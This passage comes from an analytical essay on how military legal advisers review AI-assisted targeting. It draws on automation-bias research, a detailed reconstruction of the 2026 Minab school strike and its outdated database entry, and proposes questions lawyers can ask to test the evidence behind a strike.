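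The paper also reports that both groups failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of decisions, and calls this algorithm aversion. That figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include people who had the right answer from the start and so had no reason to switch. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

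It made little difference to the cadets whether the advice came from an AI or a human. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as extensively tested. A similar description in a target packet might reassure a lawyer, even if the system was tested on tanks in open country and the target is a shop. Good performance can also encourage trust. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

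In the experiment, the cadets gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, but a lawyer conducting a review normally reads "assessed command post" first and may never form a separate view. The cadets could also see the wings and tail for themselves, whereas a lawyer may have only a summary. The experiment also did not measure what people overlook when a machine fails to alert them, such as a school that the software has not marked.

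No lawyers took part in the cadet study. Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. If they are right, no earlier experiment had tested military lawyers for it. Legal training might make advisers more sceptical of the label, or their lack of intelligence training might make them more dependent on it. The cadet results don't show which effect is stronger.

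### Does a human check make the software safe?

In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025), the international law scholars Jessica Dorsey and Marta Bo argue that targeting software can cause harm even when it only advises, contrary to a common view. Their case study is the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023. They argue that the software increasingly helps to identify, select and nominate targets, and can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Bias, system errors and speed can then weaken the oversight that is supposed to make the software safe.

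Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, adds that people often treat the software's errors as non-critical because they assume human oversight will correct them. In the furniture store example, the engineers may accept some false alarms because an analyst will review them. The analyst may confirm a doubtful building because a lawyer and a commander will see it later. The lawyer then accepts it because an analyst has confirmed it. Each has a sensible reason to rely on someone else, but nobody checks whether the store has reopened.

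Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that people in such a system increasingly approve its outputs instead of questioning the intelligence behind them. They defend the delays that critics call inefficient, because verification and legal assessment take place during those delays. They explain convincingly how review could become a formality, but they do not establish how often this happens, and their main Israeli example relies partly on reports that the military disputes.

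Defenders of the software reply that people make plenty of mistakes without it. Wolf sees no intrinsic reason for AI to produce more false alarms than a human method. Software can also correct people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

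Software could also make some of the checks that people forgot in earlier strikes. At Kunduz, a program could have instantly compared the hospital's coordinates with the no-strike list. US Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the Minab strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the founding director of the project behind Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software reversed those proportions, and commanders did not use the time saved to add more targets, analysts could examine each building more closely.

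The evidence that this happens in war is mixed so far. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* describes both the promise of fewer human errors and reports from Gaza that such systems can worsen unlawful harm in some circumstances. The same software can have either effect, depending on what the staff use it to do and which data they give it. A program that compares the furniture store with the outdated database will repeat the mistake, but one that searches recent advertisements might find that the store is holding a sale on Saturday, which would give the analyst a good reason to look again.

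## What is known about legal review before the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab while children were inside. According to The New York Times (2026), a US military investigation preliminarily found that American forces were responsible and had made a targeting mistake while attacking the naval base next door. The school building had once been part of that base, and a US target database still listed it that way. Accounts of the investigation describe what analysts and commanders did but do not mention a lawyer, so the public record does not show whether a legal adviser reviewed this target. However, enough is known about the database entry to work out what an adviser could have learned by asking about it.

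### The strike and its victims

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Julia Frankel's reconstruction for the Associated Press (2026), *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*, explains that it was one of more than thirty schools of that name for families close to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils had parents on the base, and others were local children. On the morning of the strike, bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40. When the news reached Minab, school staff phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, but many parents had not arrived when the first missile hit. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths in war, quotes witnesses who said it hit between 11.16 and 11.20.

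Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the death toll between 157 and 168. At least 95 other people were injured. In April, the prosecutor of Minab county lowered the official count from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old foetus. Some news reports cite Iranian state media for a figure of 168 children and 14 adults, which matches neither count. Airwars' figure of 157 is the best-supported minimum because its researchers traced individual names and family relationships.

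Amnesty International (2026) found that guided weapons directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the base. This suggests that the missiles hit their intended targets and that the mistake was in choosing the building. According to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), people familiar with the strike said the building was on a US target list.

### How the school stayed on the list

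Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which summarises a CNN report of 7 July. Orenstein (2026), in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, adds that the watchtowers had gone, the school had three public entrances, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The walls were blue and pink, and a Reuters investigation cited by Airwars found that they were visible from space by 2018 and that the school had posted dozens of photographs of its pupils online.

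*Обо всем знали* (2026) ("They knew about everything"), the Russian translation of a June 2026 Bloomberg article by Katrina Manson, reports that at least one American analyst, while studying possible future targets in Iran, saw that a site classified as a naval base now contained a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool, in 2019 according to one of Manson's sources. The tool was not connected to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Staff checked the site several times in the following years without correcting its entry.

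A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people developing targets did not know about it. According to Manson, the New York Times had earlier reported that the analyst told one other person and that targeting staff used seven-year-old images.

If that is right, "outdated intelligence" explains only part of the error. Images from 2019 would have shown a fence about three years old and brightly painted walls, and an analyst working that year did recognise a school. The label was older than the pictures, so someone who compared the two carefully might have caught the mistake without ordering a new image.

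It is also unclear what the target list called the building. One of the Washington Post's sources said US staff had identified it as a factory, while another knew only of an arms depot in the same area. Both accounts date from the confused first days of the war, and most later reporting describes the building as part of the base.

### Warnings that the data were old

The official target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees it, is years late in replacing it with a more automated system called MARS. Both systems displayed clear notices that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it, according to Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese summary of the CNN report.

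CNN's sources said that Pentagon leaders pressed officers for targets in the last days before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts could not update every target entry in time, so they started with "high-tier" targets such as missile launchers and aircraft, which posed the most direct threat to US forces. Many "low-tier" entries, including the Minab site, were still out of date when the war started, some by a decade. Common Dreams, which summarised the report, adds that senior officials had received messages about the problem. Senior commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two sources told Zachary Cohen of CNN that they did so for "expediency" (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

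The story has been widely published, but the claim that commanders bypassed the warnings comes from three unnamed people who spoke to one news organisation, and the Pentagon has not confirmed it. The evidence that the data were old is stronger, because Manson, the New York Times and the Associated Press all reported this, citing officials or others briefed on the case.

A complete update would have taken a long time. Manson reports that when relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, US intelligence staff needed more than a year to update the most important information on several thousand old targets there. Even without updating every entry, commanders could have left the Minab base for later in the war, after someone had looked at a recent picture, because it was a fixed site that the staff had ranked as less urgent.

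The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times version of the Bloomberg story, reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip target vetting for strikes on a campaign's first day. US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, did review its targets beforehand, but it is unclear whether it asked the intelligence agencies to vet them. If the agencies did vet the targets, they missed a school that an analyst had already found.

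### Maven's part

Earlier reports cited by The Decoder say that the Maven targeting system, which includes Anthropic's Claude model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. That does not show that Maven suggested the Minab school, since the building had been in a US database for more than a decade.

In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed human analysts. They said staff had missed subtle changes in satellite images, and had either overlooked public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Semafor calls this an error that AI would be unlikely to make. That may be true of software that compares old and new images, but not of software that only reads the database.

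Orenstein raises the possibility that software passed on the old label. He writes that investigators were examining whether an AI-assisted mapping tool had contributed, although officials thought it unlikely. If Maven or a similar tool took in the old label without checking it, the software may have given an existing mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". An article on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog argues that a force using such software must make sure it is accurate and reliable as part of the duty to verify targets. For a case like Minab, that would have to include checking the age of the records behind the software, because a test of how well it recognises ships and aerials would not have revealed an outdated label.

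The sources who described the warnings said they were in MIDB and MARS. Public accounts don't establish whether Maven also copied the notice that the entry needed updating. If Maven copied the building's label and coordinates without that notice, a person reviewing the target there would have had less reason for doubt than someone looking at the original record.

### What would a legal adviser have seen?

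Orenstein, who makes the most direct argument about legal review, writes that US doctrine places a judge advocate at each level of the targeting process and that lawyers share responsibility for verification with targeting officers and the commander. But he argues that a review based on the Defense Intelligence Agency's old label would not have exposed the error, and concludes that the failure was systemic, not individual. He describes how the process is supposed to work and does not report that a lawyer reviewed this target.

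He is right about a lawyer who received only the label, because a building on an active naval base is normally a military objective. If the packet also included a prediction that no civilians would be inside, the lawyer would have found nothing in it to object to.

But Orenstein wrote in March, before the reports about the warnings came out. If the database carried a notice that the entry needed updating, a lawyer with no training in satellite imagery could have discovered the weakness by asking whether anyone had updated it. The lawyer would have learned that the staff were about to use information they were supposed to update first, though the answer would not have revealed a school.

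Staff had reportedly checked the site several times since 2019, so a legal adviser who asked when someone had last reviewed its entry might have been reassured by a recent date. Asking for the date of the newest image would have revealed that it was seven years old.

The other obvious checks vary in how much they would have helped:

- **The no-strike list.** It might not have included the school. Wes Bryant, formerly of the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre, told the Associated Press that people there knew the list was out of date, and that staff cuts stopped the centre's work on updating it.
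- **The satellite images.** A lawyer might have noticed the painted sports field or asked what the fence was for. Trained analysts had apparently looked at the site without drawing the right conclusion, however, so a lawyer could easily have missed it too.
- **Public maps and websites.** These were the most promising source, because Orenstein reports that open mapping data showed the school. If looking up a target took two minutes, one person could have checked 1,000 targets in about 33 hours, or roughly four working days. A clerk could have done it as well as a lawyer.

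The Washington Post's conflicting account suggests another chance to catch the error. If the packet called the building a factory, its military status would have depended on what the factory made or how the Guard used it. A lawyer would have had to ask about that before giving any legal opinion, and an analyst looking for the answer might have found the school. Lawyers have less reason to ask such questions about a target labeled "naval base".

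If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders already knew that the data were old, so an adviser who found the warning and took it to the commander would have changed little by just repeating it. A lawyer could also have explained what the law required them to do about it. Orenstein considers data that were years out of date hard to reconcile with the duty to verify under Article 57 when the target was a fixed site whose new use was visible in unclassified images. On that view, the adviser could have recommended postponing the flagged low-tier targets until someone had checked a recent image of each, though the commanders could still have refused.

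Lawyers may also have reviewed the site earlier, when it first entered a war plan. A lawyer who reviewed it in, say, 2012 could have correctly called the building part of a naval base. Relying on that opinion in 2026 would have repeated the intelligence error of treating the building as still part of the base. Whether this happened at Minab is unknown.

### Mistake, violation or crime?

Most published legal commentary agrees that calling the strike a mistake does not make it lawful. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, apologised for the strike and said the United States would never do such a thing intentionally. An article in Lawfare argues that even if the strike was a mistake, US forces could still have violated the law of war if they failed to take the necessary precautions, including keeping their no-strike lists up to date. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the preliminary findings showed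 a violation that could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake".

Orenstein finds two separate violations, attacking a building that was in fact civilian and failing to check it properly. He notes, however, that the United States accepts as a defence a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was lawful. The reported warnings weaken that defence, because it is less reasonable to rely on an entry marked as needing an update. The legal scholar Adil Haque called the decision to proceed "inexcusable", according to Pearls and Irritations' *US strike on Iranian school came after ‘bypassed warnings’*.

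Commentators disagree more about whether anyone committed a war crime. Orenstein thinks a prosecution would be unlikely to succeed under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, which the United States has not joined. He reads the treaty as requiring intent and knowledge, so even gross negligence would not be enough. He also thinks commanders would probably not be held responsible for their subordinates' acts without evidence that someone had specifically warned them about the misclassified building.

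The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* is harsher. According to the paper, failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but gross failures to verify a target can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. It describes the failure at Minab as so obvious that the targeting staff could hardly deny having at least consciously accepted the risk of hitting civilians.

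The reported warnings fall between these positions, because commanders were told that many entries were old but not that this building was a school. That supports an accusation of recklessness better than one of intent, and it is less specific than the warning Orenstein has in mind. The Asser Institute's conclusion about intent therefore goes further than the public evidence. It would be much stronger if investigators found that the analyst's 2019 note had reached someone who approved the strike.

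Orenstein considers dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law, a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. It would be difficult to show that a legal adviser had such a duty, because US joint doctrine does not clearly require lawyers to check how current the intelligence is. The case would be easier against an officer whose job was to update the entry.

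Accounts differ on how much time passed between the missiles, and so on whether anyone could have called off the rest of the attack. Orenstein describes three hits and says that after the first, the principal moved pupils to a prayer room and called parents, which would have taken some time. He asks whether anyone reassessed the target before the later missiles. But a teacher who survived said the second missile came less than a minute after the first, and one pupil remembered a gap of only a few seconds. If they are right, a lawyer watching live video could not have intervened in time.

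In *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, a guest post on the blog Lawfire, Boothby (2026) sets out questions for the investigators. The post's introduction also includes the question of why Iran would put a school next to a military base. That is a fair question about Iran's duty to protect its own civilians, but an attacker must still check which building is which.

The most recent detailed legal commentary came out in November. In *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) examine the available evidence to determine whether the strike violated the law of war. Their follow-up article, *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*, considers how the United States could be held accountable. They still did not have the military's own findings nearly nine months after the strike.

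### An unpublished investigation

Within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, the routine check on whether a strike hit and damaged its target. According to CNN, these stages indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all relevant images and other intelligence. CNN's sources said this stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike, but nobody had ordered it by early July.

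A US official told CNN that a separate investigation had replaced the Defense Intelligence Agency's review. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command had appointed an Air Force general from outside the command to lead the new investigation. The official argued that it needed to be independent of any agency involved in the strike. This is a reasonable argument against relying on the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had supplied the outdated label. One of CNN's sources replied that both reviews could have gone ahead at once, and that the agency's work could have served as evidence.

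The general submitted a report in April, and Central Command kept it for further review. The US official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible error. Meanwhile, only a handful of officers could read the interviews with those involved in the strike, even though US forces were still attacking Iran. If a lawyer relied on the old label to approve the target, colleagues reviewing the next targets could not learn from that.

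Congress has also struggled to get answers. At a hearing in May, Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, pressed Cooper on why the United States had not accepted responsibility. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported another demand on 13 July. In a letter quoted by CNN, about two dozen Democratic senators told Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Cooper that there was "no justification for withholding an unclassified accounting". The UN's human rights chief and several of its independent experts have called for an outside investigation.

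President Trump first blamed Iran and later said, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. O'Connor reported in late November that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. By comparison, the Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility for the August 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

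Trumbull points out that the law of war cannot provide quick clarity after an attack, which explains some of the uncertainty in March. It explains much less of the uncertainty that remained at the end of the year, when the main obstacle was access to records. The target packet and the investigators' interviews should show whether a lawyer took part, whether the packet included the warning, and what advice the commander received. The senators asked for an unclassified account, which could answer those questions without revealing how the United States collects intelligence.

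### What has changed since

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April. In the unpublished document, which Bloomberg reviewed, the Pentagon acknowledges that targeting happens at many levels and locations at once and that no single system has emerged to connect them. It calls for everyone involved to share standardised target intelligence and not depend on local databases. This directly addresses the problem of the 2019 note, though Manson does not report that Minab prompted the revision.

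The Decoder reports that the Pentagon has announced a programme for AI agents, in addition to Central Command's wider use of AI to verify intelligence. Some targeting experts hope software will automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person for review. This check would have been useful at Minab, where the public information was better than the military's.

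Better software may not help if commanders can still ignore its warnings. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported long-standing problems with the target database, and the old system was still in use when the war began. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the project behind Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

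None of the reported changes concerns legal review. A rule requiring every target packet to show the date of its newest image and any unresolved warning would give that information to the lawyer as well as the commander. The April doctrine may already contain a similar rule, but the public cannot check.

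## When should a legal adviser challenge the factual basis of a strike?

A legal adviser should question a fact when the legal answer depends on it and the target packet does not show the evidence for it. The adviser should leave the interpretation of that evidence to the analyst. At Minab, a lawyer working this way might have discovered that the data were old, though not necessarily that the building was a school.

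A legal adviser should point out a gap in the evidence, even though the four main arguments for deference all have some truth. Those arguments are that analysts know more about targets than lawyers do, that a lawyer who second-guesses them may add new errors, that the commander answers for the facts, and that time is often short.

### What the analyst knows

A lawyer needs no intelligence training to notice that a target packet relies on one informant, or that nobody has watched the building in daylight. Few lawyers could tell a decoy radar from a real one in a photograph, but expertise helps only with evidence that the expert has examined. The CIA officer who mislocated the Yugoslav arms agency in Belgrade had guessed its position from street numbers, and anyone told this could have seen that the method was weak.

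A defender of deference might answer that lawyers will notice gaps in the evidence without knowing which ones matter. A month-old photograph may be good enough for a dam but useless for a headquarters that moves every week. The lawyer should therefore ask the analyst about the gap and accept a good explanation. "This army's brigades rarely move, because they depend on buried cables" is a good explanation because it shows why old evidence is still informative. "The target has already passed vetting" is not, because it only cites someone else's approval.

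### Asking and overruling

If a lawyer wrongly doubts that a target is an enemy headquarters, the headquarters may escape attack, and soldiers may die as a result. How much harm the mistake does depends on how the staff respond to the lawyer's doubt.

Suppose an analyst studying photographs correctly judges whether a building is a headquarters in 90 cases out of 100. A lawyer working alone from the same photographs gets 70 right, and the lawyer's errors are independent of the analyst's. They will disagree on about 34 of the 100 buildings. The analyst will be right about roughly 27 of those and the lawyer about roughly seven.

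| What the staff do when the two disagree | Wrong judgments per 100 | Buildings rechecked |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the analyst | 10 | 0 |
| Follow the lawyer | 30 | 0 |
| Check the building again | 3 | 34 |

Following the lawyer triples the errors, while checking again removes most of them, even though the lawyer is a much poorer judge than the analyst. However, 27 of the checks only confirm what the analyst already thought. The figures are invented, and they overstate the benefit of checking again, because a real recheck can also be wrong and a lawyer who has read the analyst's conclusion will tend to repeat the analyst's mistakes.

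A lawyer who says "I don't think that's a headquarters" is replacing the analyst's assessment with their own, while one who says "Nothing in this packet shows the brigade in the building after the third of the month" is questioning the assessment and leaving the analyst to answer. Todd Huntley, a former Navy lawyer, made the same distinction.

A lawyer's questions can still do harm if analysts become less careful because they expect the lawyer to catch their mistakes. Dorsey describes people tolerating software errors for a similar reason. The lawyer can reduce this risk by sending doubts back to the analyst instead of quietly fixing the packet.

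### Who answers for the facts

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee in 2026 that "we follow the law and humans make decisions," according to CNN. CNN also reports that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. On this view, a lawyer who tests the facts makes it less clear who is responsible.

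Commanders can take responsibility only for doubts someone has told them about. When the information behind a strike turns out to be wrong, investigators often excuse the commander because it came from someone else, as they did after the Belgrade bombing and the Baghuz strike. The analyst did not order the attack, so if the lawyer also disclaims responsibility for the information, there may be no one to answer for it.

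In *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* (2022), Asaf Lubin, a law professor at Indiana University, argues that intelligence agencies should have a legal duty of care. To decide whether an agency had breached it, a court or investigator would examine how well the agency had verified, debated and documented its conclusions. This would put responsibility on the people with the expertise, which is better than making lawyers answer for intelligence. It would also help legal advisers before a strike, because an agency that has to document its reasons can show them to the lawyer.

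A lawyer can question the intelligence behind a strike while leaving responsibility for the decision clearly with the commander. If the question reveals that the newest image of the target is eleven days old, for example, a commander who still goes ahead does so knowing the image's age.

### When time is short

A legal adviser can ask in about five seconds when anyone last saw soldiers enter a building, but finding out may take a day, and the staff may not have that long in a fast campaign. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) warns that the pace of the US strikes on Iran risked overwhelming the practical capacity to verify targets independently. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that critics gave a similar warning at a Washington hearing in September.

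Commanders have a weaker excuse for skipping checks if they, rather than the enemy, set a pace too fast for their staff to keep up with. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful against an opponent such as China, because the pace and scale would be very different. The 2022 US plan to reduce civilian harm describes itself as suitable for both kinds of war.

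Deptula may well be right about slow, elaborate reviews of every target. But even in a war with China, a missile launcher preparing to fire would be much more urgent than a warehouse that has stood for twenty years. A lawyer short of time should ask the commander which targets can wait.

### Why law and fact are hard to separate

Deference also depends on separating the question "Is this a military objective?" into a factual part for the analyst and a legal part for the lawyer, which is only sometimes possible. It is possible when the question is how far the furniture store stands from the apartment block, which is a matter of fact, or whether an object that merely sustains the enemy's economy can be a target, which is a matter of law.

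Many questions about a target are what courts call mixed questions, which require applying a legal standard to particular facts. Suppose a brigade's officers meet in a furniture store on Tuesday evenings and the owner sells chairs there the rest of the week, or two signallers keep a spare radio in the attic, or the brigade's commander rents a room upstairs but never works there. An analyst in a hurry might write "command post" in all three cases. The lawyer would have to decide whether each use contributes effectively to military action, and whether destroying the building on a Thursday would bring a definite military advantage. The label "command post" does not provide enough information for either decision.

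An analyst who describes a site as a "command post" has already made part of the legal judgment, perhaps without knowing it. A lawyer who replies only that command posts are lawful targets has not assessed whether the site is one.

"Hostile intent" raises the same problem. Huntley quotes a handbook on rules of engagement that defines it as a reasonable belief, based on all the known facts, that an attack is imminent. A drone operator can report that a car is speeding up. Someone who knows the definition then has to decide whether that and the other known facts make it reasonable to believe an attack is imminent.

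Whether there is enough evidence is also partly a factual question and partly a legal one, so the analyst and the lawyer need to discuss it. The analyst can help by describing what people do in a building before labeling it. For example, "six officers, three evenings in the past week, with maps" gives a lawyer much more to assess than "command post".

### Signs that should prompt a question

Six features of a packet deserve attention. Published law or proposals support some of them, while others are inferences from earlier strikes.

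| Sign | Basis | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Old evidence | Published age limits for target intelligence; the lawyer's role is inferred from Tabqa and Minab | What is the newest evidence of who uses this place? |
| A single source | Inferred from Tabqa, where one report supported a supposed headquarters | Has anyone confirmed this in a different way? |
| A normally civilian object | The treaty presumption in Article 52(3) | What shows military use now? |
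| An unexplained machine score | Partly published, in a 2026 Senate bill | What produced the score, and what has an analyst checked separately? |
| A warning in the system | Inferred from Minab | Who dealt with the warning, and how? |
| Intelligence from a partner | Published reviews identify the risk; the lawyer's role is inferred from Baghuz | How does the partner know, and can anyone check? |

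A Senate bill introduced by Kirsten Gillibrand would require extra human review of uncertain or anomalous outputs from military AI, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). This review is useful but may miss the more dangerous case, such as a furniture store that scores 87 out of 100 because of an outdated database entry, which looks neither uncertain nor anomalous. A lawyer should therefore also question a confident score that nobody can explain.

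Test results may not show how accurate a targeting system will be in a particular strike, because accuracy can change with the conditions. In early tests, the Maven targeting system correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those figures are old, and current versions may be much better, but a lawyer should still ask whether anyone has tested the system in conditions like those around the target.

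Errors can also build up when one program feeds another. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes targeting software as a chain of algorithms, each with its own flaws. If one program mistranscribes a name in an intercepted call and another links that name to the store, the final score may not show that the error began in the transcription.

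A legal adviser should question intelligence from partners because US forces have often used it without checking it. The reviews that Huntley cites recommended better guidance and training for working with partners, but they did not recommend a particular duty for lawyers.

Some of these signs are too common to be useful alone. In a city, "normally civilian" would describe almost every building on the list. It is more informative when combined with another sign. For example, a bakery that one militia reported six months ago needs far more attention than a tank that two drones filmed this morning. If the staff can't answer the lawyer's question, the lawyer should tell the commander exactly what is missing, then advise waiting, attaching a condition to the strike or rejecting the target.

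### A fixed site with an eight-year-old file

Suppose a database lists a warehouse in a port town as a naval munitions store. The newest evidence is eight years old, and nothing suggests the warehouse poses an immediate threat. The commander wants to destroy it on the first night of a war.

The lawyer has little reason to defer to expertise here, because no analyst has formed a current opinion. If 2% of such sites change use each year, about 15% will have changed after eight years (1 − 0.98^8), so a list of 200 would have about 30 wrong labels. The lawyer should recommend against validating the warehouse as a target until someone has looked at a recent image and a public map.

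The commander may reply that the enemy will move the munitions as soon as the war starts. That is a real military disadvantage, but the attackers chose the date of their first strike and could have ordered an image of the building weeks earlier. If they still can't get one, the lawyer should say that an eight-year-old label is weak evidence for bombing a building that may now store furniture. Waiting until the second night might let the enemy move some munitions, but that is usually a smaller loss than killing the people who now work there.

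How quickly evidence goes out of date depends on how easily the place could change. The age of the evidence would matter less for a runway, which is hard to convert into something else without anyone noticing, so the analyst may be able to satisfy the lawyer in one sentence.

### A moving vehicle with three minutes to decide

A pickup is heading for a checkpoint where twelve soldiers are on duty, and will reach it in three minutes. An allied militia says over the radio that the pickup is carrying a bomb. A drone crew has the pickup in view.

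The report comes from a partner, nobody has confirmed it, and a pickup is normally a civilian object, so three of the six signs are present. There is no time for a second source, but the lawyer can ask what the driver has done that an ordinary driver wouldn't, and whether the soldiers can block the road or take cover. The second answer may matter more, because if the soldiers can protect themselves, nobody has to decide in three minutes who is in the pickup.

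If they can't, and the driver has just smashed through a barrier and ignored warning shots, a strike may be lawful even though the militia's report remains unconfirmed. If the driver is behaving normally and the radio call is the only evidence of a threat, the lawyer should advise against the strike. Huntley writes that some action indicating an imminent attack must demonstrate hostile intent, and a stranger's claim about the driver's plans is not an action by the driver. This advice could be wrong, and twelve soldiers could die as a result, so the lawyer should keep watching and change it at once if the driver acts threateningly.

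Now suppose the pickup is driving away from the soldiers and may be carrying an enemy commander. It will enter a tunnel in three minutes. Waiting would mean losing the chance to strike but would endanger nobody at the checkpoint, so the lawyer can insist on stronger evidence.

The last three minutes before a strike often come at the end of a much longer operation. Before the mistaken strike in Kabul in 2021, staff watched the car for about eight hours. A lawyer in that position could use the first hour to agree with the commander on what evidence would justify a strike, leaving only a few facts to check at the end.

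### Three hundred buildings from a machine

In the third case, software nominates 300 buildings in a city and the commander wants to strike them by tomorrow evening. Each packet contains an address, a score and the words "confirmed by analyst".

According to Opinio Juris, some Israeli soldiers reportedly had 20 seconds to validate each target, though later research has cast doubt on accounts of reviews that short. At that pace, one person could review 300 targets in 100 minutes, but would have time only to read the labels. If a proper check takes half an hour, 300 checks take 150 hours. If the commander assigned ten analysts, they could finish in 15 hours.

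The lawyer can start by asking for a random check of 30 of the 300 buildings, which would take an hour and a half. If three turn out to be civilian, the best estimate is that about 27 of the other 270 are too. The lawyer should then advise against striking any building that nobody has checked.

A sample that contains no civilian buildings is harder to interpret. If 30 of the 300 buildings on the list were civilian, there would be only about a 4% chance of finding none in the sample, so a list with that many errors is unlikely. But if six were civilian, the chance of finding none would be 53%. The duty to verify also applies to each attack, and the sample can't show that a particular unchecked building is a military objective. The analysts should therefore check the rest, starting with homes and shops, and the commander can strike confirmed targets while they do so.

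As the reports about Lavender suggest, commanders can also treat a 10% error rate in a sample as permission to accept one mistake in ten. That error rate is a reason to look harder at every name or building.

Software might ease this workload. Ezekannagha argues, in a paper described in the Strauss Center's *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War*, that AI systems can improve target validation and reduce uncertainty if forces use them properly. For the 300 buildings, a program could sort the packets by the age of their evidence and compare each address with public maps. The analysts could then start with the packets most likely to contain errors.

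### Sources and dates in every packet

The easiest reform would be to require every target packet to show where its main claims came from, how old the evidence is and whether any warnings are unresolved. If adding this information took three minutes per packet, 1,000 packets would take 50 hours. Software could copy much of it from the original records.

Displaying the age and strength of the evidence would not be enough, because reviewers in the Tabqa case approved the strikes even though the file showed how old and thin the evidence was. A command could also require a named officer to explain in writing why expired evidence is still reliable before the packet moves forward. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. A rule about expired evidence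 would apply before a strike killed anyone.

Records of the legal advice itself would also help. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* recommends documenting the decisions of operators, commanders and legal advisers in a form that outsiders can review. Some advisers might write more cautiously to protect themselves, but investigators could finally learn which questions lawyers ask and how often the answers change a decision.

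### Access and training

Giving lawyers the underlying intercepts and images would let them check whether a summary matches its source. But reading this material takes time, and sharing it raises the risk of exposing informants or secret methods. When the source belongs to an ally, the lawyer may be unable to get it, as the Dutch experience before the Hawija strike illustrates. Denmark's experience there suggests that a lawyer gains more from sitting beside an intelligence officer than from receiving raw reports alone.

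Training would help lawyers understand the intelligence assessments they read. A two-week course for 200 advisers would take 400 weeks of lawyers' time, plus the cost of instructors. The course could focus on probability words, overlapping sources and the limits of each sensor. It should not try to turn lawyers into analysts, because a half-trained lawyer may be more tempted to overrule the expert.

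The Miller Center's *Losing public law values* warns that officials with little technical knowledge, including lawyers, will be less able to test the values and legal rules behind AI systems. It urges them to work closely with the engineers who build and test those systems. That could be more useful than a general course on AI, because an engineer can explain what a score of 87 means in a particular system. These proposals do not yet come with evidence that trained advisers catch more wrong targets, and psychologists have found that warning people about bias often fails to remove it.

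### Red teams

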